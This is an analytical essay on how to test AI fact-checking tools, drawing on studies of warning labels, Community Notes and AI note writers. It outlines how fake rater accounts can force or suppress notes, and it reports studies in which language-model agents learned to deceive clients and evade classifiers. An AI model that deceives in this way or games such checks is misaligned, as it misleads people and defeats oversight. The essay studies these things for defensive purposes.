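It can be sensible to infer that a claim is more likely to be true because a tool hasn't labelled it. If half of all claims are false, and the tool labels 80% of the false ones and none of the true ones, then an unlabelled claim is true with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If deceivers then switch to false claims that the tool labels only 10% of the time, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or 53%, but readers who haven't noticed the change will keep trusting unlabelled claims as if it were 83%.

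Pennycook and colleagues found the effect in two online experiments. In the first, with 5,271 people, warnings modestly lowered belief in the labelled false headlines and raised belief in the unlabelled headlines. In the second, with 1,568 people, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had warnings. When some false headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the labelled false headlines and 36.2% of the unlabelled false ones.

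On these figures, a tool that labels less than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. This assumes that the effect on unlabelled headlines does not depend on how many headlines carry labels. The effect is probably smaller when labels are rare, because readers can then infer little from a missing label.

The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified, since a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. A fact-checking assistant could try something similar by marking claims it hasn't checked or can't check. The test would need to include unchecked claims, both true and false, because unlabelled true claims may gain credibility too.

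### What four theories assume about checking

*Disclosure.* *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a model of a salesman who can hide information but can't lie about it. Suppose that trials show a remedy helps 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of patients, with each result equally likely, and only the seller knows which. If no seller publishes, buyers expect 45%, so sellers with results of 60% or 90% gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers take silence to mean 0% or 30%, an average of 15%, so the seller with 30% publishes too. Buyers then take silence to mean 0%, so a seller gains nothing by hiding results.

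This is encouraging for builders, but it requires buyers who can check any published result without effort or expense, know that the seller has a result, and assume the worst when they don't see it. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model of debate doesn't assume the worst. In the bridge example, a sceptical judge would reason that a debater who talked only about paintwork had no faulty bolt to point to, and would conclude that the bridge was safe. A reasoning tool could encourage this scepticism by listing the evidence that an honest advocate would normally provide. The list would help much less when readers can't tell whether the missing evidence exists.

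*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a speaker who can lie to an audience that can't check anything, but for whom bigger lies have worse consequences. These could be a guilty conscience, the effort of faking evidence, or the risk of punishment if the lie comes out later. Speakers then exaggerate, and an audience that understands their incentives discounts what they say. If every hotel adds one star to its true rating, readers can subtract one. But on a scale that stops at five, four-star and five-star hotels both claim five, so readers can't tell them apart.

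In this model, a fact-checker helps by raising the cost of lying, which leaves fewer speakers bunched at the top of the scale. It helps only with the lies whose cost it raises. In the invented example, the tool made fabrication a poor choice but did not raise the cost of spreading a rumour. The audience in Kartik's model also knows how much speakers exaggerate, whereas users of a new tool may not know how deceivers have responded to it.

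*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) studies a builder, called the Jury, who publishes a rule for sorting people into two groups. Each person, called a Contestant, can then spend money or effort to change the features that the rule examines. For a fact-checker, those features might be a claim's wording, sources and tone, which can all be changed without making the claim true.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example. People deserve to pass if they score at least 50, but some who score less can raise their scores a little without becoming more deserving. The Jury can restore perfect accuracy by setting the pass mark at 52, but deserving people who score 50 or 51 then have to raise their scores too. A stricter fact-checker could likewise force honest writers to spend time adding sources to claims that were already true.

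Here checking means applying a fixed rule to features that are hard to fake, and the Jury has to know how much effort faking them takes (the cost function). If faking takes no effort, no pass mark works. Llama got nine in ten deceptive stories past a classifier, which suggests that anyone with a language model can change wording with almost no effort. Builders should therefore rely on features that are harder to fake when a claim is false, such as a record held by someone else. Hardt and colleagues show that even when the cost function is known, finding a rule close to the best one can be computationally intractable, although it is feasible for a natural class of cost functions.

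*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) finds that keeping the rule secret can make the Jury's decisions less accurate when Contestants have to estimate the rule from examples. Deserving Contestants may guess wrongly about what the rule requires and fail to meet it.

*Scaling.* The payoff formula treats the chance of success as fixed, but that chance changes as both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and ask how it changes as both investments grow. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

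For example, a wall along half a border is of little use because attackers go round it, so covering the whole border is much more than twice as effective. Germany took advantage of such a gap when it invaded France in 1940, since France's fortified Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border.

If a reasoning tool has 100 weaknesses, and the builder and the attackers each independently find 10% of them, the attackers will know of about 9 that the builder hasn't fixed. If each finds 50%, they will know of about 25. At 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% to about 1. A builder who tests with small teams on both sides could therefore see the tool get worse as both sides invest more, or give up just before further investment would start to help. Testing at two or three budgets would show whether more investment by both sides currently favours the builder or the attackers.

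The optimistic version of this pattern requires the tool to have a limited number of gaps that its builder can close. That may be realistic for a tool that checks drug doses against an official list. But in political argument, people keep inventing new claims, and no amount of spending will let a tool verify a rumour about someone's motives.

### How Community Notes requires agreement

In Community Notes on X, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). It is a real case to study because X publishes the program that selects notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings the program used. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems.

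An early version, then called Birdwatch, showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Any large enough group could get a note shown by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter, describe the replacement, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating as:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

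Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and the program estimates both from past ratings. These viewpoints lie on a single dimension, which in practice usually corresponds to left and right in politics. If fᵤ and fₙ are on the same side, their product is positive and the model predicts a high rating. The last term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it, and it must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear.

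The program chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier on iₙ than on the viewpoints. It therefore attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever it can. For example, we can apply the published formula to a single note, with μ at 0.17 and raters of average leniency whose viewpoints are −0.5 or +0.5. If everyone rates the note helpful but they all come from one side, iₙ is about 0.35 and the note stays hidden. If everyone rates it helpful and they come equally from both sides, iₙ is about 0.72 and the note appears. If one side rates it helpful and the other doesn't, iₙ is about 0.29.

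Wojcik and colleagues also describe a filter that removes unreliable raters. After a first run, the program drops anyone whose early ratings match the provisional result less than 66% of the time and then runs again.

None of these steps checks a note against evidence. The program relies on the assumption that people with opposing views will rarely agree on a bad note, so an adversary who can fake that agreement doesn't need to make a false note more convincing.

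### Faking and destroying agreement

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could fake agreement between opposing viewpoints. The attacker first has a set of accounts rate existing notes, some as a left-leaning person would and others as a right-leaning person would. Once the program has assigned the accounts opposing viewpoints, they all rate the target note as helpful. In a simulation with real data from X, 100 such accounts rated 100 notes each and received viewpoint scores spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

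The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the threshold. They found that fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores. This headline figure assumes that the attacker has accounts with viewpoints anywhere between −1 and 1. For the narrower range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0%. Fewer than ten ratings could push over only 0.5% to 1% of notes in the bottom quarter, and none of those already scoring low enough to count as "not helpful".

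The analysis also found a flaw that lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. The program in effect draws a line through the ratings, from left-wing to right-wing raters, and uses the line's height in the middle as the score. If moderate left-wing raters all like a note, one "not helpful" rating from the far left tilts the line and raises its middle.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30.50, which covers ten phone-verified accounts at $3 a month each and ten ratings at 5 cents each. This seems to leave out the ratings that establish the accounts' viewpoints, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account and 5 cents each. An attacker could spread these costs over many notes, but reusing the accounts makes them easier to catch, because X looks for groups that repeatedly rate the same notes.

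The attack targets only the core of the system, and nobody tried it on the live site. X has other defences, such as recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires helpful ratings from both sides, although the fake accounts would meet that requirement by design. In response to the research, X began to calculate a second score for each note, using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and to block notes whose two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to around $3,000 per note. A builder can raise k in the payoff formula this way without making the tool stricter for honest users. However, the hundredfold increase is an estimate from the cost model, and four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes.

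An adversary may find it more useful to keep a true note hidden than to get a false one shown. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's program on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down any note they recognised as good enough to publish. When these raters made up about 12% of the total, every note the program published was unhelpful. Its filter for bad raters failed because they had shifted the consensus it used to identify them.

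When bad raters made up about 20% of all raters and targeted only one side's notes, they could suppress every helpful note from that side and leave the other side's notes almost untouched. In simulations where honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

These percentages are hard to turn into a forecast. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% to 20% would be roughly 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. At $3 each, they would cost about $170,000 to $690,000 a month. A government could afford that, but hiding so many coordinated accounts would be difficult. Suppressing a single note should take far fewer accounts, since only that note's ratings have to change. The simulated raters also followed the assumptions of X's model, including a single political dimension. Real raters may not, so the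 system could be more or less fragile than it was in the simulation.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that had appeared on posts and found that 30.2% later lost their consensus and disappeared. Once a note was visible, ratings from people who usually disagreed with its author became more negative, especially for the notes that went on to disappear. When the researchers removed these people's later ratings and reran the program, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose.

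They conclude that many of the disappearances are due more to polarised or strategic rating than to poor quality. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because removing raters who have turned negative tends to raise a note's score whether or not they were right. The stronger evidence is that these raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. Even so, the data can't distinguish coordinated attacks from ordinary partisanship. A true note disappears in either case, but a builder who catches fake accounts still won't stop sincere partisans.

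### Letting AI agents adapt during a test

Language models can adapt within hours, so a builder can use them to study how deceivers might respond instead of waiting years to find out. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had information about its own abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, had only the agents' statements. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

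One such revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% when it had no instructions about honesty, and raised the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim from 64% to 78%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which had permission to deceive, went from winning 12% of contracts to 56%. Agents lied in at least 84% of sessions even before revising their instructions, so the revision mainly made them lie more often and more successfully.

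Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, then tested the strategies they learned in nine new scenarios. Two models that had learned to deceive won the contract in all nine, while Qwen won six with its honest strategy. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better to new situations than honesty does.

The "honest" agents are a doubtful comparison. Two of them made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for unsteered agents. The paper interprets this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so these agents seem to have lied more, and in fewer turns.

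The paper's description of deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy" also goes beyond the evidence. Such a strategy has to withstand rivals over many generations, and these agents revised their instructions only once. GPT-4o served as both the client and the auditor that counted the lies, although its judgements agreed well with human ones. Most importantly for builders, the client could not check claims or remember who had lied before. Agents whose goal was to win would probably learn to lie under those conditions, because lying carried no penalty.

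The same set-up would be more informative if the client had the reasoning tool. A builder could let agents revise their strategies after every session, for 20 rounds or until their tactics stopped changing, and classify each false claim as fabricated, selective or uncheckable. Comparing the proportions of each type in the first and last rounds would replace the guesses in the invented example with measurements, at least for AI deceivers. Agents making true claims should get the same chances to revise, because honest users will also learn what the tool accepts.

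The builder could then improve the tool and run the rounds again. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) scores such a repeated contest by comparing the builder's total errors with those of the best single rule in hindsight, assuming people would have gamed that rule too. If the builder instead tests each new version against last month's deceptions, it will nearly always look like an improvement, because those deceptions weren't designed to fool it.

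## Which tests predict effects in the real world

Builders run these tests to learn something they can't yet observe, which is what a tool will do once people use it. A test's predictive validity is how well its result before release forecasts that effect. To establish it, researchers would have to test many tools, release them, and measure the same outcome in use. They could then fit a line through the results:

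Effect in use = a + b × effect in the test

The correlation between the two effects shows whether the test ranks the tools correctly, and the slope, b, shows how much of the difference between tools remains in real use. If b is 0.1, a tool whose effect is 10 points larger than another's in the test will have an effect only 1 point larger in use, even if the test ranks the tools perfectly.

With 10 tools, a measured correlation of 0.5 between test scores and real-world effects is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9, and with 30 tools the range is still about 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers would also have to release some tools that did badly on the test, because tools that all passed have similar scores, which makes it hard to tell whether higher scores predict better effects.

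The evidence from accuracy prompts, inoculation videos and the fact-checking systems on X covers one intervention at a time. It shows how well particular results held up outside the laboratory, but it is only indirect evidence on whether a tool that scores better on a test also does more good.

### Accuracy prompts and inoculation videos

An accuracy prompt is a question or message that gets people thinking about accuracy before they decide what to share. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 of their group's experiments, which had 26,863 participants in total. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the result of these experiments as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the gap between sharing of true and false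 headlines.

The same result can correctly be reported as a small effect or a large one. Suppose people would share 34% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, and a prompt lowers the rate for false headlines to 27% without changing the rate for true ones. Sharing of false headlines has fallen by 10%, while the gap between the two rates has grown by 75%, from 4 percentage points to 7. A builder forecasting how much less misinformation will circulate should use the 10% figure.

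An independent replication of *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* found a weaker effect. The original experiment asked people to judge the accuracy of a single headline before they saw headlines about the pandemic. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated it with 701 people and found no significant improvement (p = 0.67). After adding 882 more people, they found a small improvement. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

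The COVID-19 paper also cites a field experiment on Twitter that measured what people actually shared and got results similar to those of the surveys. This suggests that the surveys can predict the direction of the effect. It is weaker evidence that they can predict the size, because survey participants rated their willingness to share on a six-point scale, and a change on that scale has no obvious equivalent in posts shared.

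Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, found that people's stated willingness to share articles correlates with actual sharing on Twitter. Surveys can therefore help predict which articles will spread. The correlation doesn't show that surveys can predict an intervention's effect, because a prompt could change what people say they would share without changing what they share.

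Inoculation videos, which teach viewers to recognise manipulation techniques, have also been tested both in the laboratory and on a real platform. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five short videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. They report that the videos made people better at recognising the techniques, telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content, and deciding what to share.

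Recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it is easier than noticing it unprompted. According to Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), there is good evidence that inoculation helps people do the former, but much less that it helps with the latter. When they tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a social media feed, it had a limited effect (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform, and found that inoculation reduced engagement with those posts more than "false" tags did (*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*). General caution could also produce that result, a problem that also complicated the dispute over inoculation games.

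These comparisons suggest that a laboratory result is a better guide to real-world effects when the outcome measured is the same in both settings. A builder who wants to know whether people will notice a misleading post while scrolling should therefore test that, even if only in a laboratory.

### Community Notes and the spread of posts

X offers a closer comparison. When X introduced Community Notes, it reported an experiment in which people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts than a control group. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) then measured how notes affected whole posts in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each post that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted average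 of posts whose proposed notes never appeared but whose views, likes and reposts had followed the same course until the note was shown.

In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than its synthetic control. The falls in reposts and likes were larger than in X's experiment, partly because fewer people saw the post. Reposts per view fell by about 38% (1 − 53.9% / 86.5%) and likes per view by about 35%. Both are close to the top of the range in X's experiment, so that early test predicted individual decisions fairly well.

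It could not predict how much of a post's spread would happen before the note arrived. Measured from the moment of posting, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views, and most of the benefit came from early notes.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
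| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A larger analysis by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a bigger effect. It compared posts with visible notes to similar posts without them and estimated that notes cut later reposts by 62.0%. Most of the difference between the two analyses comes from the periods they cover. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, an estimate by Chuai's team ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. The 2024 analysis also found that notes roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts. Both analyses found that notes are slow. In the 2024 analysis, half of the visible notes took more than 18 hours to appear, while posts that received notes typically got half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours.

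Most misleading posts never get a visible note, which reduces the effect further. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a visible note when the researchers collected the data. The total effect on reposts of false posts is then roughly:

Share of posts with a note × share of reposts still to come × effect of the note

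The figures from Slaughter and colleagues imply that about 25% of reposts were still to come when the note appeared. Multiplying 7% by 25% by 46% gives a total reduction in reposts of 0.8%. This estimate combines data from different years and treats all posts as equally popular. Notes tend to appear on more popular posts, so the true figure is probably higher. A laboratory test measures only the last of the three factors, and doubling that factor would reduce reposts less than getting notes onto a fifth of false posts.

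Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test whether readers give more credit to false posts without notes. Neither their study nor the 2024 analysis measured changes in belief in true posts. Wack and Warren found visible notes on 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true, less than a quarter of the rate for false ones. Since Grok judged about half of the posts true, roughly one visible note in five was on a post it considered accurate. Grok may have misjudged some of these posts, and 37% of the notes on posts it judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

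Community Notes also has no direct way to raise belief in a true post that people doubt. Contributors can write notes saying that a post isn't misleading, but under X's rules the public never sees them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, and raters marked these "helpful" more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% of ratings versus 50.0%).

### AI-written notes

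X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer that used Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini for writing, and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

Earlier offline evaluations had found that AI-written notes could match or beat human ones. The live ratings were consistent with this. Among politically central raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet only 13.1% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer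 ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). X's program penalises notes with fewer ratings.

Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18), although the difference in how many would have become visible was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's advantage also depended on the raters' politics. Li and Bakker's model implies that AI notes led by 0.10 among raters with a viewpoint score of 0.5 on the left, but by only about 0.01 among those at 0.5 on the right. A builder who tested AI notes on a centrist panel would overestimate the notes' chances in a system that requires agreement from both sides.

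The live test also revealed a fault that can't show up in a test where every post is misleading. When raters criticised a note, they more often said it wasn't needed if an AI had written it (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

The use of AI writers has since grown quickly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer. Miller and Baxter's team works on Community Notes. In June 2026 the writer produced 52% of the notes that became visible while using 22% of the ratings. On 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed a note, its note came first. The daily number of visible notes has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. If the notes also appear sooner, AI could improve coverage and speed, two factors in the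 calculation above, even if each note is no more persuasive.

Miller and colleagues conclude that AI notes add to human ones, because 42% of posts with a visible note have only AI notes. That figure doesn't show what notes people would have written on those posts without the AI. Both papers measure ratings, visibility and views, but not how AI notes affect belief or reposts. Raters' approval is also not a direct measure of truth.

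### Chatbots that check posts on request

Users on X can also ask a chatbot whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

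Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better than the bot on X, and agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Builders who test a model through the API and then add a different prompt, search system or length limit before release have tested a different tool from the one they release.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do in similar studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines, but this did not happen with Perplexity. A test that hides the tool's name could therefore miss partisan differences in how people respond to it.

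The field data show how people use these chatbots but not what they believe afterwards. In Wack and Warren's sample of 30,390 answers from Grok, answers typically arrived within a minute, while the median visible Community Note came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't, but only 30% of its answers named or linked to a source. Chatbots may therefore have fixed the problems of speed and missing confirmations, but their effect on discernment in real-world use is still unknown.

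### Why effects change once people use a tool

Experimenters assign people to a tool, but in ordinary life people choose whether to use one, and which. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports that in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more willing to share both true and false headlines. If a tool improves its users' accuracy by 10 points but only one person in ten opens it, the average gain is 1 point. Studies may also miss the people who share the most misinformation. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* acknowledges that nobody can tell whether its surveys included such "super-spreaders".

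Paid participants read what researchers show them, whereas a person scrolling may give a note two seconds. Slaughter and colleagues found that the simplest notes were associated with a 47% fall in later reposts and the hardest to read with a 39% fall. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer than human notes and about two and a half school grades harder to read. Raters who take time over a note may prefer it for its sources and detail, while ordinary readers skip it. This is a guess based on two separate studies, but a builder could easily test it by showing people notes in a feed for a limited time.

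An effect can weaken or grow with time and repeated use. Pennycook and Rand found no significant weakening of accuracy prompts over successive headlines, but they tested only a single session. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effect of AI almost disappeared over five to ten months. In contrast, the 2024 analysis estimated that visible notes cut later reposts by 25% in the first month of Community Notes and by 71% about 21 months after its launch. Users may have learned to trust the notes, or the notes may have improved. An experiment during the first month would have predicted less than half of the later effect.

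Fact-checking archives contain few true claims, because fact-checkers choose what to check. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rate a claim "True" or "Mostly True". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. If such a test asked only whether a claim was at least mostly true, a tool that always answered "no" could score about 89%.

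People seem to ask fact-checkers about a much more dubious selection of claims than they meet in their ordinary reading. Of the questioned posts on X that received a clear verdict from Grok, it judged 51.4% true, and the share was between 49% and 58% for every named topic. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones where it could reach a conclusion. About half of people's doubts are still misplaced, so a useful assistant has to be good at confirming true claims.

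A new tool can draw people away from an old one. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok joined X to project participation in Community Notes over the next three months. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed. But if Grok replaced some notes, its net effect is smaller than a comparison between Grok and no fact-checking would suggest.

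*The response of people who make claims.* People don't seem to become more careful after their posts are corrected. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a fact-checking note appeared on one of their posts or, for matched controls, would have appeared. After a first visible note, the number of posts changed by −0.1% (confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading didn't change significantly either.

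The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been most misleading wrote 10.2% more posts after the note. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, although the evidence is only suggestive. An increase that large could cancel the benefit of the note. If every post reaches the same number of people, it would outweigh an 11.6% cut in one post's reposts for any of these accounts that had been making more than about 1.4 misleading posts in four weeks.

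This is evidence that public corrections won't quickly reward honesty, although four weeks is a short time and few misleading posts get a note. A tracker that records all of a person's errors might have a different effect.

### From checkable claims to disputed ones

All four tests need claims with known answers, but people will also use reasoning tools on questions that experts dispute. Claims range from settled to disputed, and even on the ordinary posts that Renault and colleagues sampled, professional fact-checkers agreed with each other less than two thirds of the time. A tool could therefore disagree with one fact-checker on a third of posts and still be as good as a second fact-checker.

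Forethought thinks ground truth is likely to be a bottleneck for reasoning tools once AI systems do most of the development work. AI has become good at programming partly because developers can check whether a program works. Forecasting has a similar advantage, since developers can eventually compare forecasts with what happened. In conceptual research, they depend on human judgement, which becomes relatively more expensive as everything else is automated. Forethought worries about "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. If developers use other AI systems as judges, errors in the first judges may grow as later systems learn from those judges.

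Results on checkable questions may carry over to disputed ones because some of the same skills matter on both. A tool that quotes sources accurately and notices contradictions on checkable questions will probably do so on disputed ones. Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful simply by relying on the generally sensible judgement of their underlying models. But results may not carry over, because developers can correct a tool's mistakes only where they can find them. The right answer about a medicine dose eventually replaces a persuasive wrong one, but this may not happen with a question like the moral status of animals.

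A builder can look for warning signs in three ways. The first is to group checkable claims by how much experts disagree about them. If the tool's differential balance is 15 points where experts are unanimous, 8 where a quarter dissent and 2 where they are evenly split, the builder has no reason to expect an advantage on questions that nobody can settle. If the balance is similar across the groups, there is some reason to expect one.

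Another test uses questions that were open when the model was trained and have since been settled. Forethought suggests training language models with strict cut-off dates so that researchers can test forecasting methods on events after the cut-off. Researchers could also have these models argue both sides of an old scientific dispute before judges who don't know how it ended. Such disputes may be unusual, though, because someone found a way to settle them.

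The last test doesn't require known answers. In its *Design Sketches*, Forethought proposes "flip tests", which swap the organisation or ideology associated with a position and leave everything else the same. If a tool calls a study of rent control rigorous when a left-wing institute publishes it but weak when a right-wing one does, it is responding to something other than the evidence. Passing a flip test is weaker evidence than failing one, since a tool can be wrong in the same way whichever side is named.

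None of these checks can measure whether the tool favours truth on questions without an answer. A builder whose evidence comes entirely from checkable claims should say only that the tool favours truth on checkable questions.

### Releasing a tool in stages

A staged release gives a tool to a small group first and expands only if the measurements hold up. X already treats AI note writers this way. As Miller and colleagues explain, a new writer has to pass automatic checks on its last 50 notes before human raters see any of them. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must not look abusive. A model also predicts whether people would find them helpful. After admission, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

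Hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would have a hit rate of about 1.4% by this formula, since raters find 10.4% of their notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful.

Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes. Their scores at admission and later hit rates are close to what a study of predictive validity needs, although several accounts belong to X and the writers with the worst scores were never admitted. Such a study would show whether the model predicts raters' approval, but testing whether it predicts truth would require checking a random sample of the notes and of the posts they criticise.

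A builder of a fact-checking assistant could start by running it on claims from real users without showing the users the results. Checking a random sample by hand would show the mix of claims and the tool's error rates on true and false ones. The builder could then offer the tool to randomly chosen users and compare everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, with users who didn't get it. After full release, the builder could keep withholding the tool from a small random group to see whether its effect fades or grows.

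The matched-claims test should predict the direction of a tool's effect on people who read its full output, if the builder releases the same model with the same instructions. It can't predict how many people will read the full output or which claims they will bring. To check the prediction, the builder can ask people in the offered and control groups about true and false claims that users have recently submitted, then calculate the differential balance again. If the balance in use is a tenth of the balance in the test, the builder should find out whether people ignored the tool or read its output and weren't convinced.

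A discernment test predicts how well people can judge claims with the tool when asked to. The evidence on accuracy prompts suggests that the direction of the effect may carry over to sharing, but the evidence on inoculation suggests that what people pay attention to unprompted is harder to change. A staged release should compare how often people share true and false posts with and without the tool. This comparison needs a large sample. If 2% of people who see a false post share it, detecting a fall to 1.8% takes about 73,000 viewers with the tool and as many without it.

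Tests with paid deceivers can reveal a weakness but not how often anyone will exploit it. Audits of the tool in use can measure that if they cover accepted claims as well as rejected ones. Suppose a paid team often fooled the tool with planted sources. If auditors then check 300 accepted claims at random and find no planted sources, the true rate among accepted claims is probably below 1%, and the builder may reasonably work on another weakness first. A later audit could still find planted sources, since deceivers may take months to discover the weakness that the paid team found in a week.

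Models of how deceivers adapt, and contests between AI agents, can suggest what kinds of claims deceivers will turn to next, such as rumours, but are much worse at forecasting how quickly. Comparing users with and without the tool can't check these forecasts, because deceivers respond to the platform as a whole and both groups see the same new claims. To check them, the builder would have to release the tool in some languages or regions before others, and have people classify a random sample of false claims from each every month. If rumours become more common only where the tool is available, deceivers are probably adapting to it.
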